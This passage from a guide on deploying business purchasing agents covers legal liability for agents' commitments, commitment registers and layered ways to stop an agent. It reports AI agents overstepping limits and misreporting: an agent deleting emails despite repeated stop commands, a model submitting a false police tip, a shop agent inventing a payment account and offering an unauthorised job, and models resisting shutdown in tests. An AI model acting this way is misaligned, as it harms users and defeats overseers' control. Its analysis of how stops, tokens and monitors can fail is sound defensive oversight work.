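An explicit commitment is a recognised business transaction, such as an order or a payment. An implied commitment is a statement that someone outside the organisation could reasonably rely on, even though nobody set out to make a deal. (Lawyers use "implied" in narrower senses.)

| Commitment | Type | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 40 boxes of paper | Explicit | Ordering system |
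| Deposit paid to a supplier | Explicit | Payment system |
| Acceptance of a supplier's terms on its website | Explicit | Supplier's portal |
| Refund promised in a chat | Implied | Chat transcript |
| Delivery date given to a customer | Implied | Email |
| Statement of policy, such as "returns are free for 60 days" | Implied | Every conversation in which the agent repeated it |

Implied commitments create no entry in the ordering or payment system, and it can be unclear whether a sentence is a commitment. A supplier might set stock aside after reading a forecast ("We expect to need more in April") as well as a promise ("we'll take 40 boxes in April"). The distributor should record any sentence it is unsure about.

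### What stays open after a shutdown

The number of open commitments is roughly the number an agent makes each day multiplied by the days each stays open. If an agent places 120 orders a day and each stays open for 14 working days, it will have 1,680 open orders. At $500 each, they are worth $840,000.

Shutting down the agent leaves all of these orders in place. With no new orders, the number of open orders falls by 120 a day as goods arrive, so five working days later the distributor would still have 1,080, worth $540,000. The distributor can cancel an order on its own only within the first hour, and at any moment only about 12 orders, worth $6,000, are that recent.

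About 30 of the 1,680 orders would be wrong, assuming the 2% error rate used earlier and a buyer who catches 70% of the errors in orders above $1,000. Without a list of the orders, a clerk who needed three minutes to trace each one through emails and supplier portals would take 84 hours to work out what the distributor owed.

The supervision plan's limit of $80,000 a day still allows $1.12 million of open orders. Even at the agent's usual 120 orders a day, the total would reach $1.26 million if deliveries slowed to 21 working days. The distributor therefore also needs a limit on the total value of open commitments, perhaps $1 million, with a lower limit for each supplier.

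### When an agent's words bind the organisation

In the US, the main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under Minnesota's version, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act's official comments include an example very close to the distributor's. If a company programs its computer to order goods in response to stock information, the resulting purchase order is the company's own act.

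Under the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can avoid the consequences if the system gave them no chance to correct it. To do so, they must report the error promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. The company has no equivalent right when its own software makes the error, and has to rely on its contract or the general law of mistake.

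The more recent Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) in July 2024, has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Under Article 7, parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated message is. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot avoid this solely because the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that may help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. On those factors, the distributor is responsible for its agent's orders even though other companies built the model and the software. The distributor may have a separate claim against its software supplier.

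Under Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the organisation could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the organisation did not expect it. If the distributor's agent orders 100 pallets of printer paper from a supplier that normally sells it 100 boxes, the supplier should probably realise that something is wrong. But if the agent sends an ordinary $500 order twice, the supplier has little reason to suspect a mistake, and the distributor would probably have to pay for both.

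The first condition could also cause trouble for a careful deployer. If the distributor's records show that the agent regularly confuses boxes and pallets, a supplier could argue that the error was foreseeable. Fixing known faults quickly is a better response to this risk than ceasing to record them.

Agency law, which covers people acting for others, has a similar rule called apparent authority. A company can be bound by an employee's unauthorised act if the company's own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe the act was authorised. A court might not apply this rule directly to software, because software is not a person and UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. But the distributor should expect the same kind of argument. If it has paid for the agent's $3,000 orders for months and then lowers the limit to $1,000 without telling the supplier, the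 supplier can reasonably treat the next $3,000 order as authorised.

Some lawyers doubt that a company's intention to contract extends to everything an autonomous agent agrees to. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* cites the legal scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. "Keep us stocked" might be such an instruction. Relying on this argument would be risky for the distributor, because suppliers could also use it to escape orders that the distributor wants them to fulfil. An organisation can also be liable for what its software tells people even when the claim does not depend on a contractual promise.

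### Moffatt v. Air Canada

That happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out requests made after travel.

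Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee who had received a screenshot of the chatbot's answer admitted that it contained "misleading words", but the two sides still couldn't agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also relied on the terms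 of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement price. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

As Business Law Today notes, this was not a court decision. It also concerned a consumer and a chatbot that only answered questions, and a tribunal might expect a business supplier to check more carefully than a grieving passenger. But the central reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that writes from a company's mailbox. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which suggests that deployers should keep records of how they test an agent and check its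 messages in case of a similar claim.

### Discounts, refunds and onions in Project Vend

An agent can give away money through many small commitments that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how this happened in the first phase of the office vending-machine trial. Some staff obtained discounts, and other customers used these to get their own quoted prices reduced. An employee questioned the 25% staff discount, given that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The agent announced that it would end discount codes but resumed offering them within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

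In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI "CEO" managed the shopkeeping agent and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these gave up an item's full price instead of part of it. The manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic gives these figures as counts, not total value, so it is unclear how much money the manager saved. Anthropic links the manager's weaknesses to its use of the same model as the shopkeeper.

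The manager also missed a legal problem. An employee proposed locking in the price of onions for January, and the manager drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. In another case, after a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

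One of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic made several changes at once, and many customers were trying to trick the agent, so the experiment can't show how much each change would help an ordinary business. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that a second agent running on the same model will catch the first one's bad promises.

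### Limits and checks before sending

The distributor's plan already limits orders by value, but a value limit alone would not have stopped the $260 onion contract in Project Vend. The distributor should therefore also restrict whom the agent can make commitments to and what it can discuss. For example, the agent could deal only with approved suppliers, and only about products, quantities, prices and delivery. A person would handle any discussion of credit terms, exclusive deals, legal claims or jobs.

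Ordinary software should check each commitment before it goes out. For an order, it can confirm that the supplier is approved and that the total stays within the limit on open commitments. It can also hold back any order that would set off the plan's alerts for prices or duplicates. For a delivery date or a statement of policy, it can insert text from an approved source instead of letting the agent write its own. This makes the agent less flexible in negotiations, so the distributor might let it write freely when asking questions but require fixed wording for promises.

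The organisation should also tell suppliers about these limits, preferably in the main supply contract. A useful term would provide that only orders with a number from the ordering system count, and that emails from the agent's mailbox cannot change prices, quantities or future purchases. Article 7 lets parties agree their own procedure, and such a term would make a claim based on apparent authority much harder. A notice at the bottom of each email is weaker, because the supplier may never have agreed to it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated business deals, though the European Law Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft.

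### The commitment register

The distributor's register needs enough detail that someone who has never worked with the agent could take over a commitment. The table shows two invented entries.

| Field | An order | A promise by email |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | PO-48213 | C-0917 |
| Made by | Purchasing agent, Gemini 4 Neon | Quote sub-agent 3, Gemini 4 Neon |
| Made to | Northgate Paper | Northgate Paper |
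| Terms or exact words | 40 boxes of A4 paper at $12.50 | "We will take the same quantity next month" |
| Highest likely cost | $500 | $500 |
| Authority | Repeat order under $1,000 | None; a buyer should have approved it |
| Date made and date due | 3 March; 23 March | 3 March; April |
| Can cancel alone until | 3 March, 11.20 am | Unclear |
| Evidence | Order and supplier's confirmation | Email in the agent's mailbox |
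| Status | Accepted | Correction sent, no reply yet |
| Person responsible | Piotr Lis | Helen Marsh |

The authority field should name the rule in the supervision plan that allowed the commitment, or the person who approved it. Every entry should also name a person responsible for the commitment, because the agent may no longer be running when it falls due.

If an agent is stopped after sending an order but before recording it, staff won't know the order exists. The software should first create an entry marked "pending", then send the order with the entry's reference number, and update the entry when the supplier replies. If the register is unavailable, the software should hold the order. After a sudden stop, staff need to ask suppliers only about the pending entries. The reference number also helps a supplier recognise a repeated message as the same order.

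### Signed payment mandates

In a dispute, a supplier might not trust a register that the distributor wrote itself. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, in a form that the seller can check. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

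If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve both mandates. If the agent is to buy alone, the process has five steps:

1. The user approves "open" mandates that set limits, such as permitted merchants, acceptable items and a budget. The approval screen must not depend on a language model.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents.
3. The agent uses its own digital key to sign "closed" mandates for that basket.
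4. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary software to check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones.
5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts showing whether they accepted the purchase and the payment.

A hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed record, links the mandates to that basket. If anyone later changes the price or quantity, the code no longer matches. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample open mandate that allows one pair of limited-edition trainers from one merchant and expires after an hour. If the merchant is unsure what the user wants, it can require the user to return and confirm.

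Together, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the user authorised, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. They do not show that the purchase was sensible. If the distributor's buyer mistakenly signs a limit of 100 pallets instead of 100 boxes, the mandate is good evidence that the distributor authorised up to 100 pallets.

AP2 also fits the distributor poorly for now. The item limits in an open mandate cover only one purchase, so 120 orders a day would need 120 mandates, and approving each one would bring back approval fatigue. The protocol doesn't specify how one agent passes a mandate to another, how long anyone must keep the records, or how a dispute process would use them. It also doesn't cover promises made by email. AP2 looks much more useful for a business that occasionally buys items by card.

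The protocol is still changing. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group there will draw on AP2 and a similar framework from Mastercard. Older guides describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, which the current version has replaced.

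### Finding unrecorded promises

A register can miss actions that nobody expected an agent to take. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

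Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that actions like this had minimal real-world impact. The false tip's limited impact may have been partly luck, because it was marked as spam and didn't reach investigators. The police site had held the evidence, but nobody had a reason to look. An organisation therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that its agent has sent nothing false.

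To find the commitments an agent has made, an organisation has to search the agent's outgoing messages and the forms it submits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some relevant transcripts. When Anthropic checked those in August, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of them. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

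The distributor could do the same on a small scale. Suppose its agent sends 300 messages a day, and a simple filter picks out 60 that mention amounts, dates, or terms such as "guarantee" and "next month". An AI model, preferably a different one from the agent's, then compares those with the register and passes any unrecorded promises to a buyer. The search has to cover every channel the agent can use, including web forms, because the first mistake in Anthropic's search was about which transcripts to include.

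The buyer should also read 20 of the 240 unflagged messages each day to test the filter. If the buyer found no promises in 30 working days, then probably fewer than 0.5% of unflagged messages would contain one. The filter could still miss one promise a day, so the distributor also needs evidence from outside its own systems.

### Reconciling and correcting

Each week, the distributor should compare the register with suppliers' invoices, delivery notes and complaints. An invoice with no matching entry may reveal an order or promise that the agent never recorded. An entry with no delivery or invoice may mean the supplier never accepted the order. The distributor could also ask its largest suppliers for a monthly list of open orders, which would reveal misunderstandings before the goods arrive.

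A complaint can reveal a wrong answer that the agent is also giving to other people. An Air Canada employee acknowledged the chatbot's misleading answer 89 days after Moffatt received it, and other travellers could have asked the same question in the meantime. After such a complaint, the organisation should correct the source of the error and search for everyone who received the wrong answer.

Corrections should be made quickly, because the supplier's costs grow as it acts on the promise. The distributor can usually withdraw an offer before the supplier accepts it. After acceptance, it generally needs the supplier's agreement or a legal ground such as mistake. A person should send the correction, quote the agent's original words, explain what was wrong and ask for a reply. The entry stays open until the supplier agrees, since an unanswered email doesn't show that the supplier has released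 the distributor from the promise.

If someone has already relied on the statement, a correction may come too late to avoid the cost. Moffatt had bought both tickets within five days of the chatbot's answer. In such cases, paying the difference early may be cheaper than disputing it, and the organisation should record the payment and close the entry.

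## Building the means to stop an agent

A faulty agent keeps making commitments while it runs, so the distributor needs a way to stop it within seconds. People can cut an agent off at seven places, from the chat window to the company that runs its model. Each of these stops can leave something running, so a deployer should build several and know what order to use them in.

Incident records suggest that many deployers lack the means to stop an agent. Perez used two language models from rival laboratories to classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, he found no instance of the system being stopped. When an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, mostly the technical capacity was missing, not the legal authority. The 80% figure probably overstates how often faults in general go unstopped, because an agent stopped early is less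 likely to end up in an incident database.

| Place | How the stop works | When it takes effect | What can keep running | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Someone tells the agent to stop | When the model reads the message, if it complies | Everything, if it doesn't | Very little |
| Running process | The computer or agent platform ends the program | At once if forced, otherwise after the current step | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, requests already sent | A half-finished order |
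| Credentials | An administrator revokes keys and logins | Seconds to more than an hour | The model, and any login the administrator missed | Other software that shares the login |
| Tool gateway | Software between the agent and its tools refuses requests | At the next request | The model, and tools that bypass the gateway | Other agents behind the same gateway |
| Network | A firewall blocks the agent's machine | Usually seconds | Work on the machine itself, and sub-agents elsewhere | Logging, and other programs on the machine |
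| Budget | Software enforces a limit on spending, calls or orders | At the next request after the limit | Anything the limit doesn't count | Good work on a busy day |
| Provider's service | The deployer or provider cuts off the model | At the next call to the model, or later | Requests the model has already made | Every other use of that account or model |

### The conversation

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails to an agent that she repeatedly told to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that she ran on a Mac mini and could message from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so.

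The agent started deleting anyway. At 6.00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, told it to stop at 6.02, and at 6.03 sent "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands was meant to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The figure of hundreds of emails comes from the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

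Yue explained that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so that it fits into the model's prompt. Compaction removed the instruction to wait. Her approval gate and her stop command were both just text in a conversation, and both failed on the same afternoon.

A message telling an agent to stop has no effect until the agent's software adds it to the prompt, which in some products happens only after the current series of tool calls. Even then, it is only text alongside the original task and the summary, and the model may still produce another delete command. Yue's screenshot doesn't show whether the model received her messages late or received them and kept going.

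Agents can also persist with a pointless task after people correct them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a public experiment called AI Village. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, and the search ended only when a person stepped in.

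Perez adds that, in tests, models have sometimes resisted attempts to stop them, so the means of stopping an agent must work without its cooperation.

The distributor therefore needs a separate channel that controls the software around the model. It could be a web page with one button, on a different server from the agent, with its own login. Staff should be able to use it from a phone. Some chat products intercept a particular word or command before it reaches the model, which works as a separate channel even though the user types it in the same window. The distributor should test such a command during a long run of tool calls, because an idle agent will appear to obey whether or not the software intercepts it.

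### The running process

A stop button may take effect later than it appears to. T-Systems' *Execution Management* describes what happens when someone presses the red button in its agent portal. The text stream closes immediately and the server receives a cancellation request, but the workflow checks for that request only at its next iteration. An order that the agent is already placing could therefore go out after the text has stopped.

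A stop button may not be available throughout a run. In *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a thread on ServiceNow's user forum, a customer reported in February 2026 that the button for ending a test run appeared only at certain times. The customer could find no way to cancel while the agent was waiting for more information. Other software has better support for cancellation. Agno's *Stop agent or workflow runs safely and predictably* (2025) announced that developers using its framework could cancel one agent, a team of agents or a whole workflow mid-run, with the software tracking the state of each.

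In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked 30 prominent agents for documented stop options as of 31 December 2025 and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could run autonomously but had no documented stop option. The remaining six are in neither group, so these figures don't show that ten of the 30 couldn't be stopped.

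On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. This makes people reluctant to stop an agent. If the distributor ran its customer service agent on such a platform, halting a few duplicate orders would also leave customers without answers.

The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents, so some agents may have a stop function that isn't documented, and some documented ones may be slow. The AI Agent Index website still showed the 2025 edition in June 2026, and some of these products have probably changed since that edition. A deployer should ask the vendor to stop an agent mid-task during the sales demonstration, and time how long it takes.

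A deployer with access to the computer running the agent can also end its program directly. An ordinary stop request lets the program finish its step and save its records, while a forced stop ends it immediately, even partway through a step. The agent may start again after either one, because many companies run software that automatically restarts any program that stops unexpectedly. Whoever stops the agent has to turn off the automatic restart first.

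Those who build their own agents can add a stop flag, an on/off setting that the program checks before each action. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, keeps the flag outside the agent's process so that the agent can't switch itself back on. The sample program also ends after 50 steps, regardless of the flag's setting.

The sample has two weaknesses that are easy to copy by accident. It reads the flag from an environment variable, which a program normally receives when it starts, so changing the variable from outside wouldn't affect an agent that was already running. Hemingway recommends a shared data store for real use, which solves this. The sample also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although his post recommends controls that "fail closed", meaning they block the agent when they break. A deployer can test this by deleting the flag and checking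 whether the agent continues.

### Credentials and the delay in revoking them

How quickly revoking an agent's login takes effect depends on how the receiving system checks it. If the system looks up a key in a central list at every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. Many systems instead accept an access token, a signed pass with an expiry time, and check the signature and time without contacting the issuer. Disabling the agent's account then prevents it from getting a new token, but the token it already holds keeps working until it expires.

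Access tokens from Entra, Microsoft's business login service, last 60 to 90 minutes by default, according to Microsoft's documentation. Some applications support a feature called continuous access evaluation, which lets them reject a token early when Entra notifies them, but Microsoft warns that this may take up to 15 minutes. On Google's cloud service, a change of permissions usually takes two minutes to take effect but can take seven or more, according to Google's documentation.

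The table shows what these delays would cost if the faulty purchasing agent sent 10 orders a minute at $500 each and nothing else limited it.

| Cause of the delay | Time | Further orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud permission change, usual case | 2 minutes | 20 | $10,000 |
| Google Cloud permission change, slower case | 7 minutes | 70 | $35,000 |
| Entra with early rejection, at the documented limit | 15 minutes | 150 | $75,000 |
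| Entra token that runs until it expires | Up to 90 minutes | Up to 900 | Up to $450,000 |

The last row is the worst case. If someone disables the account at a random moment, about half of the token's life will remain on average.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay but must be renewed more often. With five-minute tokens, the purchasing agent would need 120 of them in a ten-hour day, and any failure of the login service would halt buying within minutes. Reid and colleagues recommend the more direct solution of checking authority again at every privileged action. They stress that revoking a permission halfway through a task must interrupt the agent, which can't happen if the system checks only at the start. For an agent that places 120 orders a day, one extra check per order adds almost no load.

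Changing the password on a supplier's portal may not end a session that is already open, so the technician should also look for an option to sign out everywhere. The distributor can check before an incident which of its suppliers' portals offer this.

### The gateway and the network

A gateway is software that receives every request the agent makes to its tools and either passes it on or blocks it. For the distributor, it is the best place for the main stop, because a stop there takes effect at the next request and can be selective. During a suspected fault, the gateway could block new orders and outgoing emails while still letting the agent's software read a supplier's confirmation.

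The gateway should also hold the passwords and tokens, so that the agent never has them. When the agent requests an order, the gateway logs in and places it. This largely removes the problem of slow revocation, because an agent cut off from the gateway has no token to use. It also closes the route the PocketOS agent took.

Perez distinguishes "hard" stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from "soft" stops, which take away its permissions or tools. Closing the gateway is a soft stop. The model can keep running and producing requests, so the distributor continues to pay for it, but the requests have no effect. Leaving it running can be useful because the log will record what the agent would have done next.

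If an agent has found a way around the gateway, a firewall can cut its machine off from the network. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so a technician may have to close the existing ones too. The block should leave a route open to the system that stores the logs, or the record will end when people most need it. A network block doesn't help if the agent runs on the software supplier's machines, which the distributor's firewall doesn't control.

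### The budget

A budget limit can stop an agent before anyone notices a problem. Hemingway repeats a story from a developers' site about four research agents that ran for eleven days. Two of them were passing messages back and forth in a loop, thousands of times a day. Every health check was normal, and people found out only when a $47,000 invoice arrived. The story is second-hand and its details are hard to confirm, but if the loop cost about $4,300 a day, as the invoice implies, a $500 daily limit would have ended it in under three hours.

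The limit has to apply to whatever causes the harm. Suppose each $500 order costs five cents in model fees. A $50 daily limit on those fees would protect the distributor from a runaway conversation but still allow 1,000 bad orders. The supervision plan therefore sets limits on the number and value of orders, and the ordering system enforces them. Hemingway also tests a "pattern breaker" for persistent loops, which could catch a loop too cheap to reach any spending limit.

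The software has to check the limit before each request, because an alert based on the provider's bill may arrive hours later and doesn't by itself stop the agent.

### The provider's service and OpenAI's 35 seconds

An agent can't plan its next step without its model, so the distributor could stop it by cancelling the key the agent uses to reach the model. Requests already under way may still go through, and some programs switch to another company's model when the first doesn't respond. If the distributor has set up a backup model in case of an outage, the same stop has to cut off access to the backup too.

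Providers can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 under the US export-control order. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. A provider-wide stop is therefore slow by the distributor's standards, and it affects every other customer.

OpenAI has built something much faster for its own research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

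1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in the job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

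The delay occurs because the software stores recent permissions in a cache so that it doesn't have to check with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants the stop to be immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the connected jobs until Control Room is working again.

OpenAI published a wider account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

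The 35 seconds is a useful benchmark but has some limits. It is measured from the decision to intervene, whether by a person or a monitor, so it excludes the time needed to notice the fault. It covers only the model's output, so a tool call that the model has already produced may still go through. It also applies to OpenAI's research jobs. The company has separate means of taking down the services it sells, and it does not promise the 35 seconds to customers such as the distributor.

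In 35 seconds, the faulty purchasing agent could send six more orders, worth $3,000. OpenAI presumably needs a cache because its research jobs make an enormous number of requests. The distributor can stop its agent sooner with much simpler software, because a gateway that handles 10 orders a minute can look up the stop flag for every order.

The distributor should copy the rule that a broken control blocks the agent. The agent normally places 12 orders an hour, so if its gateway fails for 20 minutes, four orders will be late. Not every deployer can make the same choice. An agent that adjusts the cooling in a food warehouse could do more damage if it stopped sending commands than if it continued for a while with its last settings.

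### Stopping halfway through a transaction

An abrupt stop can itself cause harm. Perez gives the example of process plants, where cutting everything off at once can cause the very release of material that the stop was meant to prevent. Designers of machines have dealt with this problem for decades, and IEC 60204-1, a safety standard for their electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop:

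- **Category 0** cuts the power to the moving parts immediately, wherever they are.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An agent's equivalent of power is its ability to act on other systems. A Category 0 stop closes the gateway completely and forcibly ends the program. The state this leaves behind depends on when it happens, because each order starts as a pending entry in the commitment register, and the software updates the register and the stock system only after the supplier confirms.

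| When the cut comes | What has happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order goes out | Nothing outside the company | A pending entry |
| After the order, before the confirmation | The supplier has the order | The same pending entry |
| After the confirmation, before the updates | The supplier has accepted | The same pending entry, and a shortage in the stock system |

All three cases look alike in the distributor's records, so somebody has to ask the supplier. That takes one phone call when a single order is in progress, but it would take most of an afternoon if the agent had been handling 40 orders in parallel.

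With a Category 1 stop, the gateway immediately refuses new orders but lets the one in progress finish. After 30 seconds, the gateway closes completely and the computer ends the program. Ordinary software outside the agent has to run the countdown and decide what counts as the order in progress. If the distributor relied on the agent to finish and halt, it would again only be asking the agent to stop.

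A Category 2 stop pauses the agent but leaves its logins active. It suits a suspicious order that may be fine, because the buyer can check the order and let the agent continue. But the agent can act again as soon as a person or program releases the hold. In machine safety, an emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, and the distributor should follow the same rule.

The choice between Category 0 and Category 1 depends on whether it would be worse to finish the current action or to leave it half done. If the agent is sending duplicate orders, Category 1 is better, because finishing one more costs about $500 and leaves the records clean. Category 0 is better when the agent is emailing confidential prices to a stranger, because stopping the email matters more than keeping the register tidy. The distributor should have a button for each, and the supervision plan should specify who may press them.

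### Sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Stopping the orchestrator may leave its sub-agents at work, with nobody watching them. Reid and colleagues recommend three controls for this:

- **Recursive shutdown.** When the orchestrator shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- **Time-limited lifespans.** Each agent shuts down automatically after a set time, even if no signal reaches it.
- **Caps.** The platform limits the number of sub-agents running at once, how often they can call other systems and what resources they can use.

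Recursive shutdown works only if the orchestrator is running to send the signal. If it has crashed, or a technician has ended it by force, its sub-agents receive no signal. A safer design is for the stop command to keep its own list of every running agent and signal each one directly. This list requires a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, which Reid and colleagues recommend. The gateway should also block the creation of new sub-agents before anything else happens. Otherwise, one could start just after the command has read the list and be missed.

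Lifespans and caps limit the damage when the signal fails. Suppose the distributor's five quote-collecting sub-agents each send two emails a minute. With no time limit, they would go on sending 600 emails an hour once the orchestrator was gone. With a ten-minute lifespan, they could send at most 100 in total. When its lifespan ends, a sub-agent must lose its access as well as stop running, and it must not be able to extend the lifespan itself. Without the cap of five, a faulty orchestrator could start 50 sub-agents and multiply the total by ten.

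Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook, because nothing is running when the technician checks. A nightly job may restart the agent at 2 am, after everyone believes it has stopped. The agent may also have scheduled an email for the next morning. Every scheduled job should carry the agent's identity, check the stop flag before it starts, and expire after a month unless its owner renews it.

The stop flag can't cancel a schedule in another company's system. If the agent has set up a weekly order on a supplier's portal, the supplier will keep sending boxes until someone cancels the order. The distributor could block the agent from setting up recurring orders, since the agent can easily place a new order each week. If the distributor allows them, it should record each one in the commitment register.

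### A layered stop for the purchasing agent

Assume that the agent's program runs on a server that the distributor rents, and that it reaches Gemini 4 Neon through the software supplier's account. The distributor puts a gateway between the agent and the ordering system, the stock system and the mailbox. Staff have a stop page on a separate server, with one button for a hold, one for a controlled stop and one for an immediate cut. A controlled stop works in this order:

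1. **Limits in the ordering system.** These may act before anyone presses a button. Once the agent reaches its hourly or daily limit, the ordering system refuses further orders and triggers a pause.
2. **Gateway, partly closed.** When someone presses the button, the gateway refuses new orders, outgoing emails and new sub-agents from the next request. The order in progress can finish.
3. **Restarts, schedules and logins.** In the same second, the command turns off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs, and starts revoking the logins that the gateway uses for the agent. Revocation is the slowest step, so it has to start early.
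4. **Gateway, fully closed.** After 30 seconds, the gateway refuses everything. The server then ends the orchestrator and every sub-agent on the list by force.
5. **Network.** A technician watches the ordering system and the mailbox for any further activity under the agent's identity. If there is any, the agent has another route, and the technician blocks its server.
6. **Model access.** If activity continues even then, the distributor cancels its key to the model and asks the software supplier to confirm that no spare model has taken over. This comes last because it also stops anything else that uses the same account.

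The immediate cut skips the 30 seconds. The hold uses only the partly closed gateway, so the buyer can release it within a minute if the order turns out to be fine.

The limits, the gateway and the stop page shouldn't all depend on the same server or the same administrator's login, or one fault could disable them together. If the stop page is down, the technician needs written instructions for closing the gateway by hand. Staff can still type "stop" in the agent's chat, but only after pressing the button.

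## Deciding when to stop, and how fast

Even with a stop page, staff have to notice that something is wrong and decide that it justifies pressing a button. Those two steps can easily take longer than the stop itself. An organisation can shorten both with written rules and practice.

### Four questions to answer in writing

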